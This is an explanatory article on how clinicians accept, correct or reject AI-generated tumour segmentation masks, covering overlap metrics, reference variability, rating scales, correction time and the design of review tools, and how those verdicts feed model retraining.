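# Clinician review of AI tumour segmentations: accepting, correcting and rejecting masks, and retraining on the result

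## Tumour masks, and what a clinician's review of them produces

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can outline a tumour on a medical scan, and in clinical use a doctor checks the outline before anyone acts on it. A CT (computed tomography) or MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) scan is a three-dimensional grid of small boxes, or voxels, each holding a brightness value. A tumour mask is the set of voxels that a person or a model has labelled as tumour, and the edge of that set is its contour. The reviewer of a mask is usually a radiologist, who interprets scans, or a radiation oncologist, who treats cancer with radiation. The reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects the mask. Developers can store these verdicts and train a later version of the model on them, so a check made for one patient can affect the masks of patients scanned years later.

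In routine practice, radiologists mostly measure only one or two diameters of a tumour, because outlining it in full takes too long. Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a European guideline on segmentation for radiologists, say manual outlining takes from a few minutes to 150 minutes per lesion. Software can calculate a tumour's volume by counting the voxels in its mask, and masks from successive scans show whether the tumour is growing or shrinking under treatment. PET (positron emission tomography) images the uptake of a radioactive tracer. Farhadi, Esfahani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Integrated Clinical-Computational Nuclear Medicine*, call the total volume of tracer-absorbing tumour a critical measure of disease burden and response, but say manual work and inconsistent outlining still limit its use.

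Radiotherapy depends on masks more directly. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow that starts with contouring and then uses the contours to position and shape the radiation beams. A contour that misses part of the tumour can result in that part receiving too little radiation, while one that is too large exposes healthy tissue.

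### How a network produces a mask

The U-Net, a neural network design from 2015, quickly became the standard for this task. *nnU-Net* (Isensee, Petersen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a framework that configures a U-Net automatically for each new dataset. *Multi-Reference Evaluation of Deep Learning Tumour Segmentation in Multi-Sequence Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma MRI* (Pandilova, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) still uses that framework as its conventional baseline. Developers train such a network on scans in which people have already outlined the tumours, adjusting its weights until its masks resemble the human ones.

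For a new scan, the network computes a number between 0 and 1 for every voxel, nominally the probability that the voxel is tumour. A threshold then turns these numbers into a mask. Oguz, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs*, keep every voxel at 0.50 or above. Their networks outlined the placenta and the hippocampus, not tumours. When they ran the same image several times with small alterations, the outputs usually disagreed most along the edge of the organ, and the same is probably true of tumours. A thresholded contour doesn't show this disagreement, because voxels at 0.51 and 0.99 both fall inside it.

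The number is not always a trustworthy probability either. Many developers train with the Dice loss, a penalty that rewards overlap between the network's output and the training mask. In *Beyond scalar losses*, Lux, Berger and colleagues (2026) analyse how this affects voxels that look alike to the network but have different labels. Suppose 30% of a group of such voxels are labelled "tumour". Under cross-entropy, the usual voxel-by-voxel penalty, the upward push from the tumour voxels and the downward push from the others balance at an output of 0.3, the true frequency. Under the Dice loss, the push on each voxel's raw score is a nearly constant factor multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current output. The net push reaches zero only where *p* is 0 or 1, so the output moves towards one of these extremes whatever the true frequency. On a set of mammograms, the largest gap between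 predicted probability and observed frequency averaged 0.32 for networks trained with the Dice loss and 0.19 for those trained with cross-entropy. If a network is overconfident, a clinic that lowers the threshold to get a more generous mask cannot count on getting a sensible one.

### Scoring one mask against another

To compare two masks, *A* and *B*, researchers most often use the Dice score, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two sizes:

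$$\text{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The overlap score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. Surface distance measures how far apart the two contours are, in millimetres. For every point on one contour, software finds the distance to the nearest point on the other. The average of these distances is the mean surface distance, and the largest is the Hausdorff distance. Many researchers report the 95th percentile instead of the maximum so that a stray voxel does not distort the result.

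The two measures can disagree sharply. Take a spherical tumour of radius *r* millimetres and a mask that falls 1 mm short all the way round. The mask lies wholly inside the tumour, so the overlap is simply the mask's own volume, and the constants cancel:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2(r-1)^3}{(r-1)^3+r^3}$$

With a 5 mm radius this gives 128/189, or about 0.68, and with a 20 mm radius it gives about 0.92. The difference matters for measuring volume, because the small mask has lost 49% of the tumour's volume and the large one only 14%. But it doesn't show that the model draws edges worse on small tumours, since the surface distance is 1 mm in both cases.

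Häntze, Buser and colleagues (2025), in *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient*, ran a similar test on real anatomy, growing and shrinking the organ masks of 50 people by 1 mm. The average Dice score was 0.97 for the liver and 0.72 for the right adrenal gland. The score depended on shape as well as size. The left iliac artery and the left gluteus minimus, a hip muscle, both averaged 54 cm³, but the long, thin artery scored 0.76 and the muscle 0.89.

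Dice also doesn't reflect where an error is. A mask of the 20 mm sphere that is missing a cap about 9.5 mm deep loses the same 14% of its volume as the evenly shrunken mask and scores the same 0.92, but its contour misses the tumour's edge by up to 9.5 mm. The difference between the two masks doesn't affect a volume measurement, but it matters greatly for aiming radiation. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for choosing such measures, advises pairing Dice with a boundary-based measure wherever boundaries are of interest.

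### Why a tumour often has no single correct mask

Any such score needs a reference mask to compare the others against. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists an imperfect reference among the known problems with the Dice score, and for tumours an imperfect reference is almost unavoidable.

Masks of the same tumour differ partly because the images differ. In a guideline by Chupetlovska and colleagues, a liver metastasis measures 6.7 cm³ on a scan taken in the arterial phase, soon after the injection of contrast dye, and 3.0 cm³ in the later portovenous phase. A lung lesion in the same guideline measures 4.7 cm³ or 10.8 cm³ depending on the display window, the range of brightness that the screen shows. These are teaching examples, and presumably show larger differences than usual. Pandilova and colleagues studied 277 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma,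 a cancer behind the nose, whose tumours radiologists had outlined separately on three types of MRI image. In the 30 patients whose tumours two radiologists had each outlined, the measured volume changed by a median of 5.7% between radiologists and 10.9% between image types. Contrast dye reveals tissue at the tumour's margin that is otherwise invisible, so Pandilova and colleagues treat the three masks as alternative references rather than assuming that only one is correct.

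This choice changes the model's score. On 102 patients held back from training, the same model outputs had a median Dice of 0.726, 0.685 or 0.673, depending only on which image type the reference came from. Errors in aligning the images account for little of that spread. The two radiologists agreed with each other at 0.898 when working on the same image type, so that is a more realistic ceiling for a model than 1.0.

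Masks differ more between CT and MRI. In *Prospective comparison of CT- and MRI-based tumor delineation based on intraoperative navigation*, Bauer, Kühle and colleagues (2026) had one radiologist with 25 years' experience outline 15 midface tumours on CT and, four weeks later, on MRI. The median volume was 16.8 ml on CT and 28.3 ml on MRI, and the median Dice overlap between the two masks was only 0.58. Of the biopsies that surgeons later took from the resection margins, 19 contained tumour, with 18 of these outside the CT contour and 13 outside the MRI contour. Seven of the 19 came from one patient. These biopsies show that cancer extended beyond the contours an expert drew, but samples from the resection margins cannot be used to estimate the share of a tumour that a contour misses.

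Clinicians also outline the same image differently from each other, which is called inter-observer variability. For brain tumours, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* gives Dice scores between experts of 0.74 to 0.85 for the whole tumour, and a variation of about 20% when the same expert draws it again. Sometimes observers disagree about which object is the tumour. In *MRI and CT imaging for preoperative target volume delineation in breast-conserving therapy*, three of four observers outlined a benign lesion on one patient's CT. Baroudi and colleagues call inter-observer variability in outlining the target the main uncertainty in radiotherapy planning for most tumour sites. Some researchers build this variability into the score. *Clinical validation of deep learning algorithms for radiotherapy targeting*, on lung cancer, counts a stretch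 of contour as correct if it lies within 1.9 mm of the reference, a tolerance taken from the measured spread between observers.

Pathology can supply a whole-tumour reference only where surgeons have removed the tumour, and contours drawn on scans often match that reference poorly. *Accuracy of tumor segmentation from multi-parametric prostate MRI and 18F-choline PET/CT*, a study of nine patients, found that three sets of contours underestimated the tumour volume measured under the microscope by 58% to 80%. In *Quantitative 3-T multi-parametric MRI and step-section pathology of recurrent prostate cancer patients*, two radiologists outlined prostate cancer that had come back after radiation. Their contours missed the tumour completely in five patients, and where they did overlap it, the median Dice was 0.64 for one radiologist and 0.58 for the other. The prostate may be a harder case than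 some other organs, since *A comparison study between gross tumor volumes* found no significant difference between volumes from MRI and from pathology in breast cancer.

Researchers choose a reference, sometimes on weak grounds. *Reproducibility of F18‐FDG PET radiomic features for different cervical tumor segmentation methods* had masks from two radiation oncologists and, lacking a ground truth, took one physician's as the gold standard because of that physician's experience. *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, on the male pelvis, used a consensus algorithm to merge the contours of five radiation oncologists, making separate references from the contours they drew by hand and the automatic contours they corrected.

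Farhadi and colleagues warn that a model's reported accuracy can vary substantially depending on whether clinicians drew the reference mask from scratch or edited an AI's output. An edited mask keeps any contour the editor left unchanged, so a model scored against it is partly scored against its own output. An independent mask, drawn by a clinician who has not seen the model's output, avoids this, though it still reflects one person's judgement. Agreement between clinicians cannot replace an independent mask, because a shared tool can bring their outlines closer to each other without bringing them closer to the tumour. In *Computed tomography volumetry of esophageal cancer*, observers who used a semi-automatic tool agreed far better on tumour volume than observers who outlined by hand (0.86 against 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement).

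### What each verdict tells a developer

According to Farhadi and colleagues, clinicians can improve a model by accepting, rejecting or modifying its suggestions. These three responses differ greatly in how much information they provide.

A reviewer who accepts a mask has tolerated it, but would not necessarily have drawn the same one. If two experts outlining a brain tumour overlap at only 0.8, a reviewer has good reason to accept a mask that differs noticeably from their own. Researchers have devised various rating scales for judging how far off a mask may be before a clinician should no longer accept it. A reviewer may also accept a mask out of haste or automation bias, in which they follow the software when their own judgement should have overruled it. A database records such an acceptance in the same way as one that followed careful checking.

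A correction gives the developer a new mask. At a voxel size of 1 mm, the sphere of 20 mm radius from the earlier example contains about 33,500 voxels, and a reviewer who repairs the uniform 1 mm shortfall relabels roughly 4,800 of them, each with a known position. Real corrections are usually less uniform. A reviewer might pull the contour back from a blood vessel on one side and leave the rest untouched. The untouched part has the same standing as an accepted mask, since the reviewer may have tolerated it or never looked at it.

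When a reviewer rejects a mask, the developer learns only that something was wrong. The model may have outlined a benign lesion, missed the tumour or included part of a neighbouring organ, or the patient may have moved during the scan, leaving the image too blurred for anyone to outline the tumour. Unless the reviewer records a reason or someone draws a replacement, the developer has a scan known to be difficult but no mask to train on, so the worst failures can yield the least training material.

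### Two uses of the same verdict

A clinician's verdict makes this patient's mask safe to use and may also help improve the model for later patients, but a verdict that is good enough for the patient can produce poor training data. Radiotherapy planners add a margin around the target to absorb uncertainty, and *An Inter-observer Study to Determine Radiotherapy Planning Target Volumes*, on recurrent gynaecological cancer, derives the width of that margin from the measured error in outlining. A contour that runs 1 mm short may then do the patient no harm, and the reviewer is right to leave it. If a developer later retrains on that mask as though it were exact, the next model learns the error. Rejecting a mask can protect the patient completely but provide almost no training data.

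Chupetlovska and colleagues describe a process in which radiologists correct the model's masks, the corrected masks go back into training, and the need for manual work gradually falls. They present this as a principle and cite no measurement of it.

Radiologists and radiation oncologists also review under different duties and time limits. A radiation oncologist has to settle the contour before treatment because it determines where the dose goes, and contouring is a recognised task with time set aside for it. A diagnostic radiologist produces a written report, which can often give a diameter without a mask, and has other scans waiting. The European guideline warns that heavy workloads and time constraints raise the risk of relying on AI output without checking it.

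Most of the measured evidence on review comes from radiotherapy, and some of it will not apply to diagnostic radiology. Baroudi and colleagues report that automatic contouring cuts total contouring time by 20% to 40% compared with outlining by hand. But a radiologist who would otherwise measure only one diameter would not have outlined the tumour at all, so reviewing a mask may add work.

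## Deciding when to accept, correct or reject a mask

A department has to decide how much a model's mask may differ from the one the reviewer would have drawn and still be accepted, and when a mask is bad enough to discard and redraw. If it leaves this to each reviewer, similar masks will get different verdicts, and a developer who trains on those verdicts cannot tell whether a mask was rejected because it was bad or because the reviewer was strict. Departments can base these decisions on a rating scale, a maximum error, or the time a correction would take.

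### Rating scales

Clinicians in published studies have graded contours on three-, four- and five-point scales. Baroudi and colleagues recommend the five-point scale that MD Anderson Cancer Center used when it introduced an automatic contouring model. A 5 means the clinician could use the contour for treatment unchanged, and a 4 means the remaining differences are matters of style. A 3 means the contour needs minor edits, defined as those that take less time than starting from scratch or that should barely affect the outcome of treatment. A 2 means the clinician would rather start from scratch, and a 1 means the contour is unusable. Grades 4 and 5 therefore amount to accepting the mask, 3 to correcting it, and 1 and 2 to rejecting it.

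Grade 3 mixes how much work a correction takes with how much the error matters. A reviewer might need only thirty seconds to add a missed piece of tumour, and on this scale that counts as a minor edit even if the omission would have spoiled the treatment. *CT-based deep learning auto-segmentation of high-risk clinical target volume*, on internal radiotherapy for cervical cancer, grades such errors better. Its "major correction" grade covers repairing any clinically important miss, as well as substantial editing over many slices and complete redrawing.

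Other researchers have tried to make the grades less subjective. *Clinical evaluation of three deep learning contouring models* grades contours of organs and lymph node regions in the head and neck. A contour needs major correction if the reviewer would have to edit more than about a third of its slices, with a possible effect on dose. Leaving out part of the structure, or a similar error, also counts as major. A contour is acceptable if its only remaining errors are ones the observer would not bother to correct in routine practice. For *Comparison between artificial intelligence-based and manual organ delineations*, eight specialists from five professions agreed on a four-grade scale through a Delphi procedure, a structured way of reaching consensus. Its lowest grade means "delete and draw again". *Conditional organs-of-interest segmentation with plausible inter-fraction variation simulation*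 includes a grade for contours that leave the clinician unsure whether to edit or start again. Many real masks probably fall into this grade.

These last two scales number their grades from best to worst, but MD Anderson numbers them from worst to best. A stored grade of 2 can therefore mean "minor changes" in one hospital's data and "start again" in another's.

### How far reviewers agree on a grade

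Experts draw the line between grades differently, even with a written scale. In *A prospective development and evaluation of a 2D convolutional neural network-based auto-segmentation*, five experts from the institution and two from outside it graded organ contours on two cases. On the first case, the internal experts agreed that the bladder, rectum and pelvic bowel needed no edits, while the external experts agreed that all three needed minor edits. Merging these two grades produced complete agreement on several organs, including the bladder and pelvic bowel, but it also removed the distinction between accepting a mask and correcting it, which every reviewer has to make.

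Until recently, developers seldom asked clinicians to grade masks. Of 180 papers on deep learning for brain tumour segmentation published between August 2017 and September 2022, 170 reported a Dice score, and 42 of those reported no other metric. Only five (2.8%) included an assessment by clinical experts.

In an experiment reported in 2023, eight specialists (neuro-oncologists, neuroradiologists and radiation oncologists) at three American centres graded a model's masks on 60 MRI scans of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, taken after surgery or biopsy. Four specialists graded each mask from 1 ("not acceptable") to 4 ("acceptable without changes"). Their agreement was only 0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On 20 of the 60 scans, the highest and lowest grades were at least two points apart.

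Six of the specialists graded four scans a second time. They mostly agreed with their own earlier grades, with a median agreement of 0.88 on another coefficient, compared with 0.59 between pairs of different specialists. Much of the disagreement between specialists came from their different thresholds between "acceptable" and "needs minor changes". A department could reduce that part by having its reviewers grade the same example masks and discuss the results. The rest would be harder to remove, because the specialists also ranked the masks in different orders. They disagreed most about tumours with diffuse edges, uneven brightness or several separate parts, and the model's uncertainty also tended to be higher for the masks they disagreed on. A department could send such cases to a second reviewer.

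The Dice score predicted the grades poorly, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.23 with the average grade. If ties are ignored, the mask with the higher Dice score also had the higher grade in about 62 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance did better, at 0.51, or about 76 pairs in 100. Errors in volume had almost no relation to individual specialists' grades, with a median correlation of −0.1, so a mask that looks right to an expert may still give a poor volume.

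The reference masks may partly explain the weak correlation, since only one expert drew each one. Another expert's masks overlapped with them at an average Dice of 0.64, lower than the model's 0.72. The specialists also saw only one type of MRI image, and the 60 scans came from at most 11 patients with a tumour that is unusually hard to outline. Agreement is probably better on tumours with clear edges.

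### Asking which mask is better

Reviewers who compare two masks don't have to decide where one grade ends and the next begins. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded, bias‐controlled multi‐rater evaluation of human‐versus‐AI brain metastasis segmentation*, tested a model called TUM-SAM on tumours that had spread to the brain. One network finds each tumour and draws a box around it, and a second redraws the contour inside the box. Three physicians independently outlined the tumours of 20 patients. Each then compared pairs of contours drawn by the model and the other two physicians, without knowing the source of either, and had to pick the better one. They chose the model's contour over those of the three physicians in 86.8%, 81.2% and 85.7% of comparisons respectively.

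Han and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source of contours a score *β* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

After adjustment for differences between raters and patients, the model's probability of winning was between 54.5% and 56.0% against each physician. The confidence intervals all stayed above 50%, but the advantage is far smaller than the raw counts suggest. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to the adjustments and to forcing all four sources into one consistent ranking. Another likely cause is the ridge penalty they added because some of the contests were nearly one-sided. It shrinks the scores towards zero and so pulls every probability towards 50%. A probability of 56% corresponds to a difference in scores of about 0.24, whereas 85.7% would need about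 1.8. So 55–56% is better treated as a cautious estimate than as the raters' true preference free of bias.

In the raw figures, a barely visible advantage counted as much as a large one because the physicians could not declare a tie. They also compared only tumours that the model and all three physicians had found, which excluded the metastases that the model missed. Preferring a mask doesn't mean it should be accepted, because the better of two contours may still be too poor to use.

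The physicians consistently rejected one kind of model contour. When a tumour had a dead or fluid-filled centre, the model sometimes outlined only the bright rim and left out the middle. Reviewers can check for this error.

### Error limits tied to the use of the mask

The limit on acceptable error should depend on what the mask is for. In radiotherapy, clinicians can calculate how much a contour error changes the radiation dose. Baroudi and colleagues cite a limit of 1 Gy (gray, the unit of dose) and 1% of the volume for a healthy organ. They also show contours of the duodenum and small bowel that clinicians accepted despite a Dice score of 0.61. The model had put the border between the two organs in the wrong place, but both organs have the same dose limits, so the mistake did not affect the plan. Conversely, they report contours with scores above 0.90 that several observers agreed were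 unacceptable.

The tolerable error can also vary between patients. According to *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* (Wong, Shum and colleagues, 2026), keeping the mean dose to one parotid gland below 20 Gy reduces the risk of severe long-term dry mouth. Suppose a contour error makes the calculated mean dose 2 Gy too low. If the plan shows 10 Gy, the true dose is 12 Gy and the error is harmless, but if the plan shows 19 Gy, the true dose is 21 Gy, which is over the limit.

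The two spheres from the previous section show how the decision to accept, correct or reject a tumour mask can depend on what the mask is for. The error limits in this table are invented for illustration. They are 20% of the volume for measuring the tumour, and 3 mm at any point on the contour for radiotherapy.

| Mask | Volume missing | Largest contour error | Measuring volume | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
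| 20 mm radius, a cap missing on one side | 14% | 9.5 mm | accept | correct or reject |
| 5 mm radius, 1 mm short all round | 49% | 1 mm | correct or reject | accept |

Tracking a tumour over time can tolerate even more error, as long as the error stays the same. The sphere of 20 mm radius has a volume of 33.5 cm³, and the mask without the cap measures 28.8 cm³. If the tumour shrinks by a quarter under treatment and the next mask again misses 14%, the measured volume falls from 28.8 to 21.6 cm³, which is still a 25% reduction. If the reviewer repairs only the second mask, it measures 25.1 cm³ and the tumour seems to have shrunk by only 13%. A radiologist tracking a tumour therefore has to treat both masks the same way, and correcting only one can be worse than correcting neither. A radiation oncologist, however, has to repair the missing cap every time.

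### Correction time

Many departments introduce a contouring model to save time, so correction time is an obvious basis for deciding whether to accept, correct or reject a mask. The model's running time is a poor substitute because it leaves out the clinicians' work. In *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk*, outlining ten head and neck organs took 21.2 minutes by hand and 0.33 minutes with the model, an apparent saving of 98%. Clinicians' checks and adjustments brought the total to 9.25 minutes, reducing the saving to 56%.

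Similar evidence exists for tumours. In *Automated segmentation of brain metastases with deep learning*, five trainee and five senior radiologists outlined 203 brain metastases with and without a model, and the model cut the median time per tumour by 42%. They were diagnostic radiologists, but they outlined every tumour for the study, not in routine work.

Average correction times hide large differences between reviewers. In *CT-based auto-segmentation of multiple target volumes for all-in-one radiotherapy*, two oncologists corrected a model's masks for ten patients with rectal cancer. One took 164 seconds per patient and the other 671, although their times for drawing by hand were much closer, at 1,515 and 1,858 seconds.

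On time alone, correcting a mask is better than rejecting it whenever the correction would take less time than drawing a new one. Suppose drawing a tumour by hand takes 20 minutes and reviewing the model's mask takes 2. If the correction takes 6 minutes, the total is 8 and the reviewer saves 12. If the correction takes 25 minutes, the total is 27, whereas rejecting the mask and drawing a new one would take 22 in total. The 2 minutes of review are spent in either case, so the cutoff for correcting is 20 minutes.

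The reviewer has to make that estimate early. If correcting a mask takes 25 minutes and drawing a new one takes 20, starting again saves time only during the first five minutes of the correction. After that, less than 20 minutes of correction remain, so finishing it is faster.

The same numbers show when the model is worth using at all. Let *p* be the share of masks that need the 6-minute correction, and let the rest need 25 minutes. If reviewers reject the bad masks and redraw them, the average time in minutes is

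$$2+6p+20(1-p)=22-14p$$

This is below 20 once *p* exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. If reviewers try to correct every mask, the average is 27 − 19*p*, which is below 20 only once *p* exceeds about 37%. So even a fairly poor model is useful if reviewers are willing to reject some of its masks.

But time should not be the only criterion if a bad starting contour also biases the final one towards it. Researchers have measured this effect, called anchoring, by comparing corrected masks with masks drawn independently. Suppose the model's contour is 10 mm off on one side and correcting it would take 15 minutes. Under the time rule, the reviewer should correct it. If the reviewer moves the contour only 7 mm, the department has saved 5 minutes but left a 3 mm error that the reviewer might not have made when drawing from scratch. Stopping early also makes the correction look faster, so a department that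 compares models by correction time may favour one whose errors its reviewers tend to leave in place. For the same reason, we cannot tell from the two oncologists' times in the rectal cancer study whether one was more efficient or the other more thorough.

A better rule is to correct a mask only if correcting is quicker than redrawing and the corrected mask is likely to fall within the error limit for its use. Under this rule, a large error may justify redrawing even when correcting would be quicker.

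### Errors that a correction can and cannot repair

*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Zhu, 2026) proposes a more formal version of this decision for models that learn to outline a new structure from a handful of example masks. The software first chooses whether to accept its own mask, query the clinician (by requesting a click or a short correction, for example), or defer the case to a full review.

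Zhu starts from the set of masks that the system could reach from its current state *s*, given the kinds of edit it allows and the clinician's remaining time. This is the reachable set, $\mathcal{M}(s)$. The correctable set contains only the reachable masks that are good enough for their clinical use:

$$\mathcal{M}^{C}(s)=\{\hat{y}\in\mathcal{M}(s): C(\hat{y};\eta)=1\}$$

Here *ŷ* is a mask, and *C* equals 1 if the mask is acceptable within a tolerance *η* that clinicians set. If the correctable set is empty, no permitted edit can produce an acceptable mask, so querying the clinician would waste their time and the system should defer.

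This separates the size of an error from how easy it is to repair. The hole that TUM-SAM leaves in some metastases may remove a large part of the volume, but a tool that fills enclosed holes could repair it in one action. Another mask may be nearly right, yet more clicks can't repair it because experts disagree about where the tumour ends. An uncertainty map, which shows where the model is least sure of its mask, doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

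Even when the set is non-empty, the system should query the clinician only if the answer is worth the interruption. Zhu compares the expected loss from stopping now, by accepting or deferring, whichever is lower, with the expected loss after the clinician's answer plus the loss from the query itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all losses, including the risk of harm, are converted to minutes. The loss is 20 for deferring, 30 for accepting the current mask and 3 for accepting a repaired mask. A query takes 2 minutes and has a 60% chance of repairing the mask. The expected loss after the answer is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.8, so the query is worth 20 − 9.8 − 2 = 8.2 minutes and the system should ask. With a 5% chance of repair, the value falls to −1.15 minutes and the system should defer.

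The correctable set depends on the tools and the time allowed as well as on the image. With a freehand brush and no time limit, a clinician can turn any mask into any other, so every case for which an acceptable mask exists is correctable. With a 20-minute limit, the test for correctability is close to the time rule above. The test also shows only that some series of edits would lead to an acceptable mask. The estimated chance of repair has to account for whether a reviewer would make those edits or stop early because of anchoring.

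No system can calculate the correctable set exactly, because that would require knowing which masks are acceptable for each tumour. Zhu suggests training a second model on recorded and simulated corrections to estimate the chance that a case is correctable. If the simulated clinicians are more skilful or patient than real ones, the estimates will be too optimistic and the system will prompt clinicians for help with cases it should defer.

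The paper is a proposal and reports no new data or clinician study. Zhu describes a first test that would need only existing scans and simulated users. If the estimate did no better than chance on data from outside the training hospitals, or added nothing to a simple prediction of mask quality, Zhu would consider the framework's foundation to have failed. The paper also sets out rules for updating a model from clinicians' answers, which are relevant to how a department releases a new version.

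## Designing the review screen and the correction tools

Reviewers apply a department's rules through software. The design of the review screen affects what they notice and can make one verdict much easier to give than another. The correction tools affect how much of the mask each edit changes. Researchers have tested the tools far more than the screen, so many of the reasons for choosing one layout over another are still untested.

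### When the mask appears

The software can show the mask as soon as the scan opens, or hide it until the reviewer has looked at the scan. Showing it immediately is quicker and can alert the reviewer to a tumour they would have missed. Hiding it lets them form their own opinion first, which should reduce anchoring. But a hurried reviewer may click through the first step without studying the scan, and the software couldn't detect this.

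One compromise is to ask the user for something small before showing the mask, such as a diameter or a click on the tumour. A radiologist who would measure the diameter anyway loses almost no time. *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (Dong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes Hi-Seg, a tool that outlines a lung nodule only after the user clicks on it. The click shows that the user found the nodule, but not where they would have drawn its edge. A tool that waits for a click also can't point out a nodule the user has overlooked.

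Researchers testing scribble tools and uncertainty maps have usually shown the mask from the start, so their results can't establish whether showing it later would be better.

### Overlays, outlines and paired images

The screen can display a mask as a layer of colour over the tumour or as a thin line around it. Colour is easy to spot while scrolling through a large scan, but it obscures the brightness differences that the reviewer needs to judge the edge. A line leaves the tissue on both sides visible, but it is easier to miss around a small tumour. A slider or key that hides the mask lets the reviewer use colour to find the tumour and then check the edge without it.

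In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2026), Moturu, Komolafe and colleagues tested a colour overlay in diagnostic radiology. Their model marked possible tumours in red on whole-body MRI scans of children with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, a rare predisposition to cancer. A slider, initially set to 50%, faded the red from opaque to invisible. Two radiologists each read 25 scans with the overlay and then 25 different scans without it, clicking on every suspected lesion.

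Both radiologists took longer on average with the overlay, one of them only slightly. That radiologist marked 88 locations with the overlay and 74 without it, while the other marked 22 with it and 59 without. Both reported less stress but more effort with the overlay. Moturu and colleagues suggest that it helped the second radiologist dismiss false alarms. The study counted suspicions without checking them against confirmed tumours, so the overlay may equally have led that radiologist to overlook lesions.

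The radiologists always used the overlay first, so practice alone could have made the later readings without it faster. The overlay was also very noisy, with at least 50 wrongly marked pixels for every correctly marked one, because tumours occupied so little of each scan. Dismissing red patches over normal bone marrow takes time, so a more precise model might not slow radiologists down in the same way.

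A clinician reviewing PET/CT needs both images, because PET shows where tracer uptake is high and CT shows the anatomy in more detail. *Multimodal Interactive Lung Lesion Segmentation* (Hallitschke, Schlumberger et al., 2023) compared a side-by-side display with linked cursors to a single-image display with a button for switching between PET and CT. Four medical experts outlined lung lesions using an interactive model. They were considerably slower with the single-image display, and one also produced a much worse mask. Side-by-side display is probably the better choice, but each expert used each layout on only one or two scans, so a difficult lesion could account for part of the difference.

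### Which slices the reviewer must open

A tumour of 20 mm radius crosses about 40 slices when the slices are 1 mm apart. A screen that allows acceptance after one slice makes it easy to miss errors in the rest. The software could instead enable the accept button only after the reviewer has opened every slice that contains the mask, plus several beyond each end. The extra slices matter because a mask that stops too early can look perfect on every slice it covers. This requirement doesn't ensure that the reviewer examines each slice, and it adds time to the review of every good mask.

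Hi-Seg gives the user much less to review. It shows three slices per nodule, one in each direction through the centre. The user can check them quickly but would miss an error elsewhere on the nodule.

### What each verdict costs the reviewer

If the software preselects "accept", or files every mask that nobody objects to, masks are accepted even when the reviewer does nothing. This is convenient when almost all masks are good, but the stored data don't show whether a clinician approved a mask or nobody opened it, and a developer would train on both kinds. The software can instead offer three buttons, with none preselected, and keep the case open until the reviewer chooses. The whole-body MRI software handled follow-up this way, requiring the radiologist to choose "no follow-up", "follow-up" or "biopsy" to finish a scan.

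Even with three equal buttons, accepting a mask takes one click, while correcting it can take over a hundred. Mody (2026), in *Automated quality assurance of deep learning contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy*, recorded how many mouse clicks radiation oncologists needed to correct a tumour mask. The reported savings imply that one oncologist used about 129 clicks with an ordinary brush and about 30 with an interactive model on one patient, and about 196 and 6 on another. A reviewer who is short of time has a strong reason to accept a borderline mask when correcting it takes that many clicks, so an easier correction tool may change verdicts as well as save time.

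Recording why a reviewer rejected a mask makes the rejection more useful to the developer, but if only rejection requires an explanation, reviewers have an incentive to choose a different verdict. Letting them pick the reason from a short list with a single keypress would keep the extra effort small. If the reviewer then draws a replacement, the software can identify most of the error by comparing the two masks, so a stated reason is most valuable when nobody redraws the tumour.

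### The manual brush

To correct a mask with a brush, the reviewer opens a slice, sets the brush size, paints in any tumour the mask missed, erases anything it wrongly included, and moves to the next slice. Only the painted or erased voxels change, so the reviewer knows exactly what each stroke has done.

The drawback is that errors that span many slices take a lot of work to correct. If the mask of a tumour with a 20 mm radius falls 1 mm short all the way round, the reviewer has to extend the contour on about 40 slices, even though the error is the same on all of them.

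### Models that respond to scribbles

Interactive models take the reviewer's marks as extra input and compute a new mask. The PET/CT system that Hallitschke and colleagues built works as follows:

1. One network proposes a mask from the PET and CT images.
2. The user either accepts it or draws scribbles, using one kind for tumour that the mask missed and another for tissue that it wrongly included.
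3. The software converts the scribbles into distance maps. A voxel counts as close to a scribble if the path between them crosses little change in brightness, so a scribble mainly affects similar tissue nearby.
4. A second network takes the two images, the current mask and the distance maps, and returns a new mask.
5. The user looks at the new mask and either submits it or adds more scribbles.

The second network needs examples of user input during training, and collecting enough from real clinicians would be slow. Hallitschke and colleagues simulated the input by placing small ellipsoids at random inside the reference tumour and just outside it. In their test, all four experts reached an acceptable Dice score with the system, while most scored close to zero with GraphCut, an older method. The experts also improved the first network's proposal on a scan from a different dataset, although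 this was a single scan.

Mody's "AI pencil" applies the same approach to head and neck tumours. Its refinement network is a small U-Net with five inputs: the CT image, the PET image, the current mask, the tumour scribbles and the non-tumour scribbles. During training, software compared the first model's mask with the reference, drew artificial scribbles where they differed, and adjusted the network until its new mask matched the reference more closely. The user scribbles on one slice, and the network returns a mask for the whole volume.

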